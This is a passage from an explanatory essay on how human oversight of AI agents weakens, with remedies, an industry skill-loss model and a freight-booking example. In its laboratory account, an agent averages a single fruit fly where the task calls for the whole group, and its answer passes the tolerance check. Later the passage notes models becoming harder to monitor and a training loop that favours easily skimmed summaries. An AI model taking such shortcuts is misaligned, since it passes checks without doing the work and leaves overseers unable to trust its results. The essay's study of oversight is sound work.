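A complete record may also be useless in practice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of American presidents. The answer is two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at a normal pace.

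Passi and Singh also spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to work out an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead it used only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The team found the shortcut only when it looked at how the agent had worked.

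For example, if three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, their average speed is 10. An agent that measures only the fly moving at 10 gets the right answer, but it would get a wrong one if it picked a different fly. A freight agent that judged the market by a single carrier's price could look just as reliable until that carrier changed its rates.

A good display can make some errors easy to see. The project's lead researcher used a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should move in turn. If the two lines rise and fall together, an expert can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. But one common mistake leaves the graph looking normal. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. Someone reading a one-page freight summary might similarly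 notice a high price at once but miss a delivery date that is off by a day.

These cases come from one laboratory, where specialists had time to examine agents as part of their job. They show that expert reviewers can find errors that aren't visible in the final answer, but they can't show how often such errors occur or whether reviewers in a busy office would find them.

### What could be done about it

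*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new data. Its account of human weaknesses draws on earlier experiments. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies but have not tested them together on people overseeing agents.

Some measures add deliberate friction. A clerk might write down what a load should cost before seeing the agent's price, so that the price doesn't influence the estimate. Others change which decisions reach a person, for example by presenting related bookings together and leaving simple checks to software. A third group monitors the reviewers. A clerk who spends less and less time on each contract but approves the same share may have stopped reading them. A company can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such monitoring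 to judge employees' performance.

The other three groups concern how work is organised. Staff could regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. The person who approves a booking shouldn't gain from approving it, and a company that wants careful review shouldn't reward its reviewers for volume.

Passi and Singh focus more on power and responsibility. They argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people must understand the system, see what it does, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. They say agent makers have focused on the last of these because a confirmation button is easy to add. They want companies to require access to records and independent review before buying an agent, and to decide in advance who may stop it. Otherwise, the person overseeing the agent is blamed for failures they had no real way to prevent.

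Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage figures partly support the objection, since experienced users changed how they supervised agents. The experiment with dangerous commands is evidence against the objection for people who still approve one action at a time.

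Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A vendor that builds in such safeguards may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the safeguards work.

### Which losses could grow with adoption

A company restarting review would face most of these losses whatever its competitors did. Only the losses that get worse as other companies drop review matter for lock-in.

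| What review needs | What a company can do alone | How other companies could make it harder | Evidence for that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ask less often, and about whole plans | Vendors design for the majority who don't want to be asked | One vendor changed its default after most users had skipped requests, but users can change it back |
| Skill | Train, practise and hire | Nobody trains the people it would hire | None at the level of an industry, only short studies of individuals |
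| Time | Pay for more reviewers | Partners' agents send more work and allow less time for it | Growing output in software, nothing comparable from freight |
| Records | Log its own agents' actions | AI developers have fewer customers who read the records | Tests show models becoming harder to monitor, but don't trace this to adoption |

When every company stops training at once, the loss of skill becomes a problem for the whole industry. Suppose 40 freight companies have five experienced clerks each, and a tenth of the clerks leave the trade every year. If only one company drops review, it can later hire five of the roughly 200 clerks in the industry. If all 40 stop training for five years, about 118 clerks remain (200 × 0.9⁵). If every company then wanted five clerks again, the industry would be 82 short, and higher pay could only move clerks between companies until new ones finished training.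 The shortage could be larger, because clerks with nothing to review may leave sooner.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that most directly links one company's carelessness to another's ability to review. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and a developer counts those approvals as successes, the next version may produce more such summaries. A careful freight company that bought the same agent would then find the agent's work harder to review because of how other customers had behaved. This would be an effect of adoption, and no company could undo it by training its own clerks.

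This is still a hypothesis. A developer could test it by training one version of an agent on all approvals and another only on approvals from reviewers who had caught planted errors. The same clerks would then read both versions' summaries, and the developer would compare how many bad bookings they caught with each.
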